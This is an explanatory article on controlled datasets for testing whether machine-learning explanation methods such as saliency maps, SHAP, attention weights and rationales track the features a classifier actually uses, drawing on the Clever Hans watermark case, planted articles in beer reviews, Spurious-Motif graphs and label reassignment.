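# Controlled Datasets for Testing Whether Explanation Methods Track Causes or Correlations

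## What does it mean for an explanation to track a cause rather than a correlation?

Explanation methods in machine learning show which parts of an input led a trained model to its output. Many of these models are classifiers, which learn to sort inputs into categories from examples marked with the correct category, called the label. The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a feature, such as a pixel or a word) by its importance to the output. A saliency map displays these scores as a heat map over an image. People use these explanations to check whether a classifier works for good reasons. To test the explanations themselves, researchers build controlled datasets by adding features to images or texts and choosing whether each one correlates with the label, so they know in advance what a correct explanation should show.

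*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows why explanations need such tests. It compared two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics on small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to them. The other was a deep neural network. They did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network, according to the paper's supplement. But the high scores in the network's saliency maps lay on the horse and rider, while those in the Fisher vector classifier's maps lay on a photographer's copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a mark, and the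 people who built and used the benchmark had missed it.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the watermark weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a sports car changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse of around 1900 that could supposedly count but actually took cues from its questioners' faces. The watermark was what is now called a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label and that a model uses even though it has no meaningful connection to the task.

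The researchers proved that the classifier relied on the watermark through an intervention, in which they changed only the watermark and observed the output. The saliency map showed them where to edit. A bright mark with sharp edges might receive high scores for reasons unrelated to the label, so testing whether the map tracked the classifier's reliance requires knowing what it would have shown had the watermark been equally common on horses, cars and boats. The deep network offers a partial comparison, because its map gave the watermark little weight and its output did not depend on the watermark. But the two classifiers differ in design, and the researchers applied different variants of the explanation method to them, so the contrast does not isolate the role of the watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran the missing comparison on cats and dogs, and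 found high scores on a watermark whether or not it was correlated with the label.

The watermark was also only part of how the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the saliency maps into groups and found that some centred on the watermark, some on the horse and rider, and some on the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses. A model can use a feature for some inputs and not for others, so the claim that "the model relies on the watermark" is vague unless it specifies which inputs.

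### What the explanation methods compute

The simplest feature attribution for a neural network is the gradient, the rate at which the score for a class changes when one pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps. A gradient can be zero for a feature that plainly mattered, because the output may have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

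$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all features then sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference that the explanation is supposed to account for.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse maps, starts from the output instead. As Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*, it splits the decision into contributions from single pixels. In a neural network, it passes the output score back layer by layer, keeping the total the same in every layer. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same procedure to words. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network, where each unit responds to some visual pattern. It weights the maps of those responses by the gradient of the class score and adds them into one coarse saliency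 map.

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a closed box and vary its input. LIME switches random parts of the input off, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them; the coefficients are the scores. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. With n features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known, the Shapley value of feature j is

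$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

It is the change in the output when we add feature j to the features already known, averaged over every order in which we could add the features.

Two other kinds of explanation, attention weights and extracted rationales, are common for text. Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute to set how much each word contributes to the next step; researchers later began to read them as importance scores. Extracted rationales come from two-stage models, in which a selector picks a few words and a classifier decides from those words alone. Concept scores measure the importance across many inputs of something people can name, such as a colour or the presence of a dog. The causal concept effect compares a model's predictions with and without the concept. TCAV finds a direction in the network's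 internal activity that separates examples of the concept from other examples, and measures how often a step in that direction raises the class score.

These definitions differ enough that the methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every feature attribution depends on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right mathematically, but it leaves open whether any of the scores mean what users think they mean.

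### Three questions about a feature

Users often take a high score to mean that a feature was a cause. That could refer to any of three questions:

- Does the feature cause the label in the world?
- Is the feature associated with the label in the data?
- Does changing the feature change the model's output?

A watermark does not make an animal a horse, but it was correlated with horses in the dataset, and editing it changed the Fisher vector classifier's output. For the deep network, the first two facts are the same, but editing the watermark had almost no effect on the output.

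Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream and drownings. Raising ice cream sales in the input of a model that predicts drownings raises the predicted number, even though ice cream doesn't cause drownings. They prove that effects on a model's output single out the direct causes of the real outcome when the features include every direct cause and no consequence of the outcome, the data reflect the causal structure faithfully, and the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. Few image or text classifiers come close to meeting these conditions.

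An input's effect on a model's output is much easier to study than causes in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the real properties of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output in a purely technical sense, and researchers can study that relation without knowing what causes what outside the computer.

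Their paper also shows how easily a method can measure association instead of effect. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and in the data the two are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with even chances. Computing a Shapley value requires specifying what the model would output if x₁ were unknown. One option is to infer x₁ from the observed x₂. Then x₂ gets a score of 1/4 when both features are 1, because it carries information about x₁. The other option is to draw x₁ from its overall distribution, regardless of x₂, and then x₂ gets exactly zero. Janzing and colleagues argue for the second option because it is the only one in which a non-zero score implies that the model depends on the feature. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions generally agree only when the features are independent.

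Most controlled datasets are designed so that the planted feature does not cause the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical procedure in which researchers first set an image's label, at random if necessary, and then choose what to add to the image according to that label. Because the label determines the planted feature, erasing a planted watermark would not change whether the animal in the image is a dog or a cat. When researchers ask whether an explanation tracks a cause, they are therefore usually testing the claim that the planted feature changes the model's output.

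### Four causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Four small graphs, where X is the feature and Y is the label, cover most of the features in this literature.

| Role of X | Graph | Example | Is X associated with Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | X → Y | A mutation (X) raises the risk of a disease (Y) | Yes |
| Effect | Y → X | A disease (Y) alters a structure visible in a scan (X) | Yes |
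| Confounded feature | X ← C → Y | A photographer (C) adds watermarks (X) and prefers horses (Y) | Yes |
| Suppressor | X → G ← Y | Breakfast (X) and diabetes (Y) both raise blood glucose (G) | No |

Confounding is an association between two variables that have a common cause. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the PASCAL VOC images were crawled automatically from the photo site Flickr, and that the horse images very often had a copyright watermark. The photographer is a plausible common cause of the horse and the watermark. When testers plant a feature according to the label, it belongs in the "effect" row, even if they call it a confounder.

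A model that learns only to predict cannot distinguish among causes, effects and confounded features. Suppose a feature X and a label Y are both present in 40 of 100 examples and both absent in 40, while only X is present in 10 and only Y in 10. These frequencies could arise if Y copies X four times out of five, if X copies Y four times out of five, or if X always copies a hidden variable C and Y copies C four times out of five. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies, so the best prediction is the same in all three cases. An explanation computed from the trained model has no further information to distinguish them. Clark and colleagues therefore leave it to subject experts to decide whether a highlighted feature is a cause.

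Confounding alone does not make a feature bad to use. Clark and colleagues describe a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and visible changes in a patient's scans. The scan is then a confounded feature, but both links are biological and stable, so a model that uses it may work well on new patients. The horse watermark is a bad feature because it depends on photographers' habits, which are not stable in that way.

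A suppressor is independent of the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. In the breakfast example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a simplified formula gives an expected glucose reading of 125 both for a diabetic who has not eaten and for a healthy patient with a carbohydrate intake of 100. A good model has to take breakfast into account, although breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. Lighting or weather can be a suppressor in photographs, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). A suppressor can be distinguished from the other three roles in the data because it shows no association with the label on its own. Whether an explanation should highlight a suppressor is still disputed.

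### Why natural data cannot check an explanation

With ordinary data, nobody knows which features a model uses. Zhou and colleagues imagine X-ray images from two hospitals, one of which is a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. A model could reach high accuracy using either the timestamp or the tissue, and a correct explanation would highlight the timestamp only if the model used it. If the explanation highlights tissue, the tester cannot tell whether the model is sound or the method missed its use of the timestamp. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem in 2017. They could think of no empirical test that separated a faulty model from a faulty explanation method, so they turned to axioms.

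To get round this problem, some evaluations test whether explanations agree with human judgement, for example by measuring how much of the importance falls inside a box drawn around the object. Such a test can reject a correct explanation and accept a wrong one. In the horse case, an annotator would have drawn the box around the horse, so the saliency map on the watermark would have failed, although the watermark was what swayed the Fisher vector classifier. A map highlighting the horse would have passed and misled readers about what the classifier used. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar doubt about SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient whose inventors recommended it for its cleaner, more legible maps, since it is not clear that a correct map should be smooth.

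The other common test removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), which reported the horse watermark four years before the better-known paper, used this test on its LRP maps for the Fisher vector classifier. The researchers scrambled image regions in order of score and found that the LRP ranking did better than random rankings. This is some evidence, though random rankings are easy to beat.

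Removal tests also have more specific faults. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with scrambled pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, which alone can lower the score. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing the higher-ranked one doesn't change the answer, so the test scores it as useless. A stricter variant deletes the feature from the whole dataset and trains a new model. But if the original model used one feature and the new one does equally well with another, the test wrongly rejects an explanation that identified the right feature. Haufe and colleagues add that removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy, so a removal test rewards methods for highlighting features with no association to the label. This is a fault only if explanations are meant to reveal association,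 because the drop is a fair result for someone asking what the model uses.

Cutting out the horse watermark avoids most of these objections because it was a small, clean edit to a single nameable thing, and pasting the same watermark onto a car had the opposite effect. But the researchers could make that edit only once they knew about the watermark. Zhou and colleagues observe that when an artefact is known in advance, one can simply compare outputs with and without it. People turn to explanation methods for artefacts that nobody has anticipated, and natural data provides no way to score explanations of these. A tester who plants the artefact can score the explanation against it, provided that the model actually learns to use it.

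## How is a dataset built in which only one of two matched features tracks the label?

The comparison missing from the horse case requires a matched control feature, a planted feature of the same kind as the one under test but unrelated to the label. Researchers have built such comparisons within a single input, between versions of a dataset, and between two labellings of the same inputs.

### Three ways to build the comparison

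The most direct way is to put both features into every input. Zhou and colleagues did this with beer reviews, where they edited two sets of articles ("a" and "the") and let only one set follow the label. The model, the review and the kind of word are the same for both sets, so a method cannot favour the informative set just because articles are common or look unusual. Only the positions of the words have to differ. A method that favours early words could therefore pass by luck, so the researchers built a second version with the positions swapped.

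Other researchers add one feature to the images and vary its correlation with the label across versions of the dataset. Clark and colleagues started with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In one version, a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appears on 50% of each. Half of all the images carry the watermark in both versions, in the same place, so only its distribution between cats and dogs differs. Another version has no watermarks in the training images. They trained networks on each version and then explained the networks' outputs on the same test photographs, with and without the watermark.

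This set-up separates four possible reasons for a high score on the watermark:

- If the score reflects information about the label, it should be high mainly for networks trained on the 80/20 version. A missing watermark also points to "cat" there, so the empty corner should score high too.
- If it reflects novelty, it should be high only for networks that saw no watermarks in training.
- If the watermark acts as a suppressor, the score should be higher after 50/50 training than after training without watermarks, because the network has learned to cancel a mark that covers part of the animal.
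- If edges and brightness are enough, the score should be high for every network whenever the test image has the watermark.

The drawback is that the comparison is between different networks, which also differ because of random variation in training. Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks per version to average out these differences, using five random starting points on each of five splits of the data.

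*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) uses the same images with two sets of labels. Yang and Kim pasted objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for each of 100 object-scene combinations. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object does not help predict the scene label. Because both networks are given the same images, differences between the images cannot explain a difference between the networks' saliency maps.

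Yang and Kim assume only that the pasted dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network. They compare the two networks because nobody knows exactly how important the dog should be in the scene network, and different methods produce scores on different scales. If they had only required low scores for the dog in the scene network, a useless method that gave every pixel zero would have passed. That method fails the comparison because its score for the dog is no higher in the object network. But a method could give the dog far too much importance in both networks and still do well if the gap between them was large.

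### The beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 reviews from the BeerAdvocate dataset, 10,000 of them for training, and gave each one a random positive or negative label. With the real ratings, a model could have relied on words like "delicious" and ignored the articles. With random labels, a model can do much better than chance on new reviews only by using the articles. (The same paper applies a similar procedure to photographs of birds.)

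The researchers then split each review at its midpoint. In the version called CN ("correlating" then "non-correlating"), they change every article in the first half to "a" or "the" according to the label. For the second half, they pick one of the two words at random and change every article to that word. In NC, the first half gets the random word and the second half follows the label. The articles that follow the label are the informative feature, and the articles in the other half are the matched control.

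Here is an invented review: "Pours a deep amber with an inch of foam. The taste is sweet and the finish is dry." It has 18 words, so the midpoint falls after "foam", with two articles on each side. If "the" stands for positive and "a" for negative, the procedure can produce four texts:

| Edited review | Label in CN | Label in NC |
|---|---|---|
| Pours *the* deep amber with *the* inch of foam. *The* taste is sweet and *the* finish is dry. | Positive | Positive |
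| Pours *the* deep amber with *the* inch of foam. *A* taste is sweet and *a* finish is dry. | Positive | Negative |
| Pours *a* deep amber with *a* inch of foam. *The* taste is sweet and *the* finish is dry. | Negative | Positive |
| Pours *a* deep amber with *a* inch of foam. *A* taste is sweet and *a* finish is dry. | Negative | Negative |

If both random choices are 50/50, the four texts are equally likely in both CN and NC. The two versions then contain the same kinds of text and differ only in the rule for the label, so the swap works much like Yang and Kim's relabelling. In the first and last rows, the control articles agree with the label by chance, so a model can learn which half matters only from reviews like those in the middle two rows. The edits leave some bad grammar, such as "a inch", but the models train on text edited in the same way, so this does not create the problem that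 scrambled pixels cause in removal tests.

### How to score an explanation against the planted words

For methods that give every word a score, Zhou and colleagues measure the attribution share, written Attr%. This is the fraction of all importance that falls on a chosen set of features F. If sᵢ is the score of feature i, then

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so for them Attr% is the total weight on the chosen words. For an accurate CN model, Attr% should be close to 100% for the informative articles and close to zero for the control articles. A larger set of words gets more importance even if a method spreads importance evenly, so the natural baseline is the set's share of the words in the text. If attention were uniform over the 18 words of the invented review, for example, the two informative articles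 would get 2/18, or 11%.

Rationales have no scores, because a word is either selected or left out. If R is the set of selected words and C is the set of informative articles, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap C|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap C|}{|C|}$$

A rationale consisting of all four articles in the invented review has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Precision matters more than recall here. All the informative articles in a review are the same word, so any one of them reveals the label, and a rationale can be correct with low recall. A rationale with low precision, however, includes words unrelated to the label.

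### Attention found articles, but often the wrong ones

The attention experiment used a small recurrent network that reads each review in both directions. The network builds a vector for each word from the word and its context, gives each vector an attention weight, and passes the weighted average to a linear classifier. Zhou and colleagues first tried a simpler dataset with no control feature, in which every article in a positive review becomes "the" and every article in a negative one becomes "a". The network was over 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention, so the weights were barely better than random at identifying the only words that mattered.

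The first network trained on CN seemed to be a success, since it put its attention exclusively on the informative articles. The first network trained on NC showed no such pattern. The researchers then trained ten more networks on each of the three datasets, and all of them were again over 97% accurate. These are the results over all 11 runs, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points:

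| Dataset | Words | Share of text | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Articles (all informative) | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| Simple | Other words | 92.1% | 89.7% | 2.4 |
| CN | Informative articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| CN | Control articles | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| CN | Other words | 92.1% | 78.2% | 24.7 |
| NC | Informative articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
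| NC | Control articles | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |
| NC | Other words | 92.1% | 75.4% | 16.7 |

In NC, both kinds of article received about three times as much attention as their share of the text, and the control articles received slightly more than the informative ones. Attention highlighted articles in general but did not distinguish those that determined the label from those that didn't.

CN looks better on average, but the standard deviation is larger than the mean. One run that placed about 95% of its attention on the informative articles and ten that placed about 8% there would produce roughly these figures. This fits the account of the first network and suggests that the other ten did little better on CN than the networks trained on NC. A tester who had trained only the first network on CN would have concluded that attention weights identify the words a model uses.

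The network may reach 97% accuracy with so little attention on the only useful words partly because each vector mixes a word with its context. The vector at "foam" can contain information about the article "the" a few words earlier, so weight on "foam" may pass that information on. Attention weights fail this test when read as scores for the words themselves, which is how people usually read them, though one could argue that they correctly describe how the network combines its vectors.

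### A rationale can contain the cause and still mislead

Rationale models seem safer, because the classifier receives only the words that the selector chooses. Zhou and colleagues tested two. One trains its selector by reinforcement learning, which rewards selections that lead to correct predictions. The other makes the yes-or-no choice for each word continuous, so that ordinary gradient training works. Both models normally favour short, unbroken passages, but articles are scattered through a text, so the researchers dropped the preference for unbroken passages and trained the models to select a fixed percentage of the words.

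On the simple dataset, with targets between 7% and 15% of the words, both models selected the articles almost perfectly, except that the continuous model at the lowest target tended to pick the first few words of a review, along with some articles. These results are much better than attention's on the same data, but the simple dataset contains no control articles that the models could select by mistake.

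On CN and NC, the targets ranged from 3% to 9%. The rationales again consisted almost entirely of articles, and every model was over 97% accurate. But the models missed some informative articles and selected control articles instead, and their precision was well below the best possible value. The problem was worse for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

For most of these targets, the best possible precision is below 100%. Informative articles make up about 4% of the text, so a model that has to select 9% of the words cannot reach a precision much above 45%, even if it finds every informative article. A fair evaluation therefore compares each model with the highest precision possible at its selection rate. At the 3% target, there are enough informative articles to fill the whole rationale, so any control article in it is clearly a mistake.

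Suppose a CN model explains its positive verdict on the second text in the table by selecting one "the" from the first half and one "a" from the second. The rationale contains the cause of the verdict, and the classifier saw nothing else, but a reader cannot tell which word mattered. The reader might conclude that the classifier responds to articles anywhere in the review, or to a mixture of the two. Words left out of the rationale had no direct effect on the classifier, but some of the selected words may have had none either. Zhou and colleagues consider a stray control article more misleading than a stray "foam" because it looks so much like part of the real rule. They suggest pruning rationales after training to remove such words.

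This criticism assumes that the classifier ignores the control articles it receives. That may not hold, because *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the selector reads the whole text and can create a correlation that was not in the data. For example, full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector passes one on only when the review is positive, the classifier can use it to predict the label perfectly. In the paper's example, a trained model gave "." as its entire rationale for a review of a beer's appearance.

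The same thing could happen in CN. If a selector passed on second-half articles only for positive reviews, the control articles would become informative to the classifier, and the high accuracy would not reveal it. Zhou and colleagues saw no sign of such collusion in their experiments. Changing a control article inside the rationale and watching the output would show whether a given model uses the control articles.

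It is less clear how often such collusion occurs. Liu and colleagues describe the full-stop case as cherry-picked. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on a random 10% of the words in each review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. But the first classifier did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may largely have memorised accidental patterns. The experiment shows that a classifier can easily learn from meaningless fragments, but not that a trained selector will usually exploit this.

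Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words that push the classifier towards the wrong label. The classifier is then trained to treat those words as uninformative, so the first selector no longer benefits from choosing them. In tests on six text datasets and two graph datasets, this method produced significantly better rationales than other recent methods.

### A dial for the correlation: Spurious-Motif

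Graphs make it easy to vary the strength of a correlation continuously. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and a graph neural network classifies it by passing information along the edges. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spurious-Motif, a dataset of 18,000 artificial graphs. Each graph joins a small motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label.

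Each motif has one partner among the bases. When the researchers build a training graph, they choose the motif C with equal chances and then choose the base S with probability

$$P(S) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } S \text{ is the partner of } C \\ \dfrac{1-b}{2} & \text{for each of the other two bases} \end{cases}$$

At b = 1/3, the base is independent of the label. If the tree is the partner of the house and b = 0.9, 90% of the houses are attached to trees, 5% to ladders and 5% to wheels. A network that used only the base would classify nine out of ten training graphs correctly. In the test graphs, motifs and bases are paired at random, so it would do no better than chance.

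The matched comparison is between the same bases at different values of b, as with the watermark on cats and dogs. The base is not a matched control for the motif, because the two are different kinds of shape. Testing several values of b gives information that a single pair of datasets would not. Wu and colleagues took the five parts of each graph that a model ranked as most important and measured what share of them belonged to the motif. For a network with attention weights, the share was 18.3% with independent bases, 18.2% at b = 0.7 and 13.4% at b = 0.9. Three other interpretable designs showed the same pattern, so a tester who had stopped at 0.7 would have seen almost no effect.

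An ordinary network trained at b = 0.9 scored 33.6% on the test graphs, which is chance level for three classes. However, it scored only 43.0% when trained with independent bases. The test graphs also have much larger bases, with an average of 89 nodes per graph compared with 25 in training. Much of the difficulty is therefore unrelated to the correlation, and only the drop from 43.0% to 33.6% can be attributed to b.

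Wu and colleagues proposed a method called DIR, which splits each graph into a supposed cause and a remainder. It swaps the remainders between graphs during training and penalises the network if its errors depend on which remainder it gets. DIR did better than the alternatives at every setting, but its accuracy fell from 47.0% with independent bases to 39.9% at b = 0.9.

Explanations on this benchmark have since improved. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by the probability that a randomly chosen important edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 50% is chance. It lists DIR at 78% for b = 0.5 and 49% for b = 0.9. The paper's own technique takes the edge scores from an existing method, GSAT, and feeds them back into the scoring network for another round. With one common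 type of graph network at b = 0.9, this raised the figure from 72% to 80% without retraining, while prediction accuracy stayed at 44%.

The last two numbers make it unclear what the benchmark measures. The ground truth is always the motif, because the motif determines the label, but a model that is wrong about more than half of the test graphs can hardly be using the motif well. An accurate explanation of its mistakes might have to highlight the base. DIR makes its final prediction from the selected part alone, so if it selects the base, it uses the base. Its low score at b = 0.9 is then due more to the model learning a shortcut than to the explanation misdescribing the model. Spurious-Motif's ground truth describes the model only if training succeeded, whereas in the beer reviews, random labels and high accuracy link the ground truth to what the model does.

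Even a network that uses the motif may need only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, 2021) examines an older benchmark in which a network classifies the nodes of a planted house and the accepted explanation is the whole house. A network might recognise a node from just the triangle of the roof or the square below it. The paper compares candidate explanations by entropy, where lower is better. For the nodes at the shoulders of the house, the whole house scored 0.96, while everything within the network's reach scored 0.93.

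The opposite risk is that an explanation identifies the class but leaves out causes of the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, for some tasks, the smallest part of a graph sufficient to identify the class can have zero faithfulness, a measure of whether an explanation contains everything responsible for the prediction and nothing else. Himmelhuber recommends that, before scoring any method, researchers search for the motif that the particular trained network uses for each class and take that as the ground truth.

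## How can a tester be sure that the trained model uses the planted feature?

A planted feature can match the label in every image without affecting the model's decisions, because the model may have learned another feature that predicts the label equally well. An explanation that leaves out the planted feature is then correct, but the tester will count it as a failure.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They trained a small eight-layer image network to tell birds from dogs, then showed it skies and bamboo forests without animals. It labeled 97% of these images with the animal that had been paired with that background. The researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned to use the background, so their ground truth gave all the importance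 to the background and none to the animal.

The 97% shows that the background was enough for the network to decide, but the network may also have used the animal. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset, it did well on backgrounds alone, animals alone, and both together. Such a model might answer "dog" whenever it detects either a dog or bamboo, in which case a saliency map that highlights the dog is not wrong. Pictures of dogs against the sky would be more informative because the animal and the background are associated with different labels.

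The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers defined the ground truth. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with the ground truth on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The methods scored between 0.06 and 0.70 against a plain mask of the background. When the researchers weighted the mask by the attributions for the same background without an animal, the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad, a variant of the gradient, went from 0.075 to 0.98. Scores against the weighted mask seem mainly to measure whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal, which reveals little about what the model uses.

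Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give a more extreme example of a model that ignores planted features. They trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they showed it each object separately, it classified both edge objects correctly but gave the same answer for both central ones. Two images are hardly a realistic training set, and the network had never seen an object on its own, but the example shows that a model can have perfect accuracy while ignoring half of the planted features.

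Some recent benchmarks still assume, without testing, that the model uses the planted feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of six shapes on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six shapes have the same distribution of backgrounds, so a model cannot use the background to tell them apart. The paper assumes that the model uses the whole shape, although a few pixels in the middle might be enough to tell a filled circle from an empty one.

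### Relabelling the data so that nothing else works

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by making every other feature less predictive of the label. In a step called label reassignment, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then plant the feature according to the new label. The random labels in their beer reviews are the special case r = 0.5.

Suppose a model ignores the planted feature and matches the original labels with accuracy a. Since the flips are random, its expected accuracy on the new labels is

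$$ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

The first term covers the cases where the model is right about the original label and the label stayed the same. The second covers those where the model is wrong and the label flipped. For example, a model that was 90% accurate on the original labels can expect 74% at r = 0.8. The formula is a straight line in a, so its maximum is at one of the ends, where a is 1 or 0. Without the planted feature, therefore, no model can expect an accuracy above

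$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With more than two classes, the tester chooses a probability for each possible change from one label to another, and the bound is the largest of these probabilities.

A model whose expected accuracy on new data is above the bound must be using the planted feature. The data have to be new because a large network can memorise the random labels of its training images. A model can also beat the bound by luck on a small test set. For N test images, the chance that a model without the planted feature reaches an accuracy of p or more is at most

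$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n}\,(p^*)^n\,(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

In their experiments with birds, Zhou and colleagues used 200 test images for each pair of species. An accuracy of 95% means that the model got at least 190 of them right:

| r | Most correct answers a model can expect without the planted feature | Chance of 190 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.8 | 160 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
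| 0.9 | 180 | 0.008 |

At r = 0.5 or r = 0.8, a network's chance of passing by luck is too small to matter. At r = 0.9, a tester who trains 100 networks could expect about one to pass without using the planted feature, so that tester needs a larger test set.

The tester can also use the check to decide which models to leave out. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on bird photographs at r = 0.5 and scored explanations only for the 70 that reached an accuracy of over 95%. As with the beer reviews, the networks never receive inputs unlike those in their training data.

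Beating the bound proves that a model uses the planted feature, but not that it uses nothing else. At r = 0.5, no other feature carries information about the label, so a nearly perfect model has little room for other influences. At r = 0.8, a model with 95% accuracy may also be using the bird. Zhou and colleagues estimate how much by applying Shapley values to accuracy. If p is the model's accuracy, the planted feature's share of the credit is at least

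$$\frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

For p = 0.95, the minimum is 100% at r = 0.5 and 67% at r = 0.8. At r = 0.8, explanations that give the watermark 70% or 100% of the importance are both acceptable. The tester has to choose between a precise ground truth for an artificial task and a vaguer one for a more realistic task. Shortcuts in natural data usually occur alongside other predictive features, as the watermark on the horse photographs did, so a method may score better or worse on the artificial task than it would on natural data.

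Even at r = 0.5, accuracy depends only on which class the model picks, whereas most explanations are about the model's score for a class. A network could raise its score slightly for larger birds without ever changing its answer. An attribution method that gave the bird some importance would then be penalized for describing a real effect. Zhou and colleagues accept that an uninformative feature can influence predictions, but argue that methods meant to show what contributes to performance should still not highlight it, and that such influences should shrink as accuracy rises.

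### When the absence of a feature is evidence

A tester who knows that the model uses the planted feature may still not know where in the image the evidence lies. Suppose every positive image has a watermark along the top edge and every negative image has one along the bottom. A model can solve the task by checking only the top edge and answering "negative" when it finds no mark there. For a negative image, the empty pixels at the top then decide the answer. If the tester's ground truth covers only the visible mark at the bottom, a correct saliency map will fail the test.

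Zhou and colleagues avoid this with what they call the joint effective region. The effective region φₗ(x) of an edit is the set of pixels or words in the input x that the edit changes. The joint effective region is the union over all the edits that the tester might have made to that input:

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

In the example, the region consists of both strips in every image. If only the positive images get a watermark, the region covers the same spot in the negative images, where the absence of the mark is the evidence. If the watermark can appear anywhere within a rectangle, the region is the whole rectangle.

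Using the joint effective region makes the test more lenient. A map that highlights the bottom mark will pass even if the model uses only the top one. The watermark in the bird experiments was the text "IMG" followed by four digits, and a network might need only one of those letters. The joint effective region can therefore show that importance outside it is misplaced, but not that importance inside it is in the right place. Adding a matched control feature makes the test stricter.

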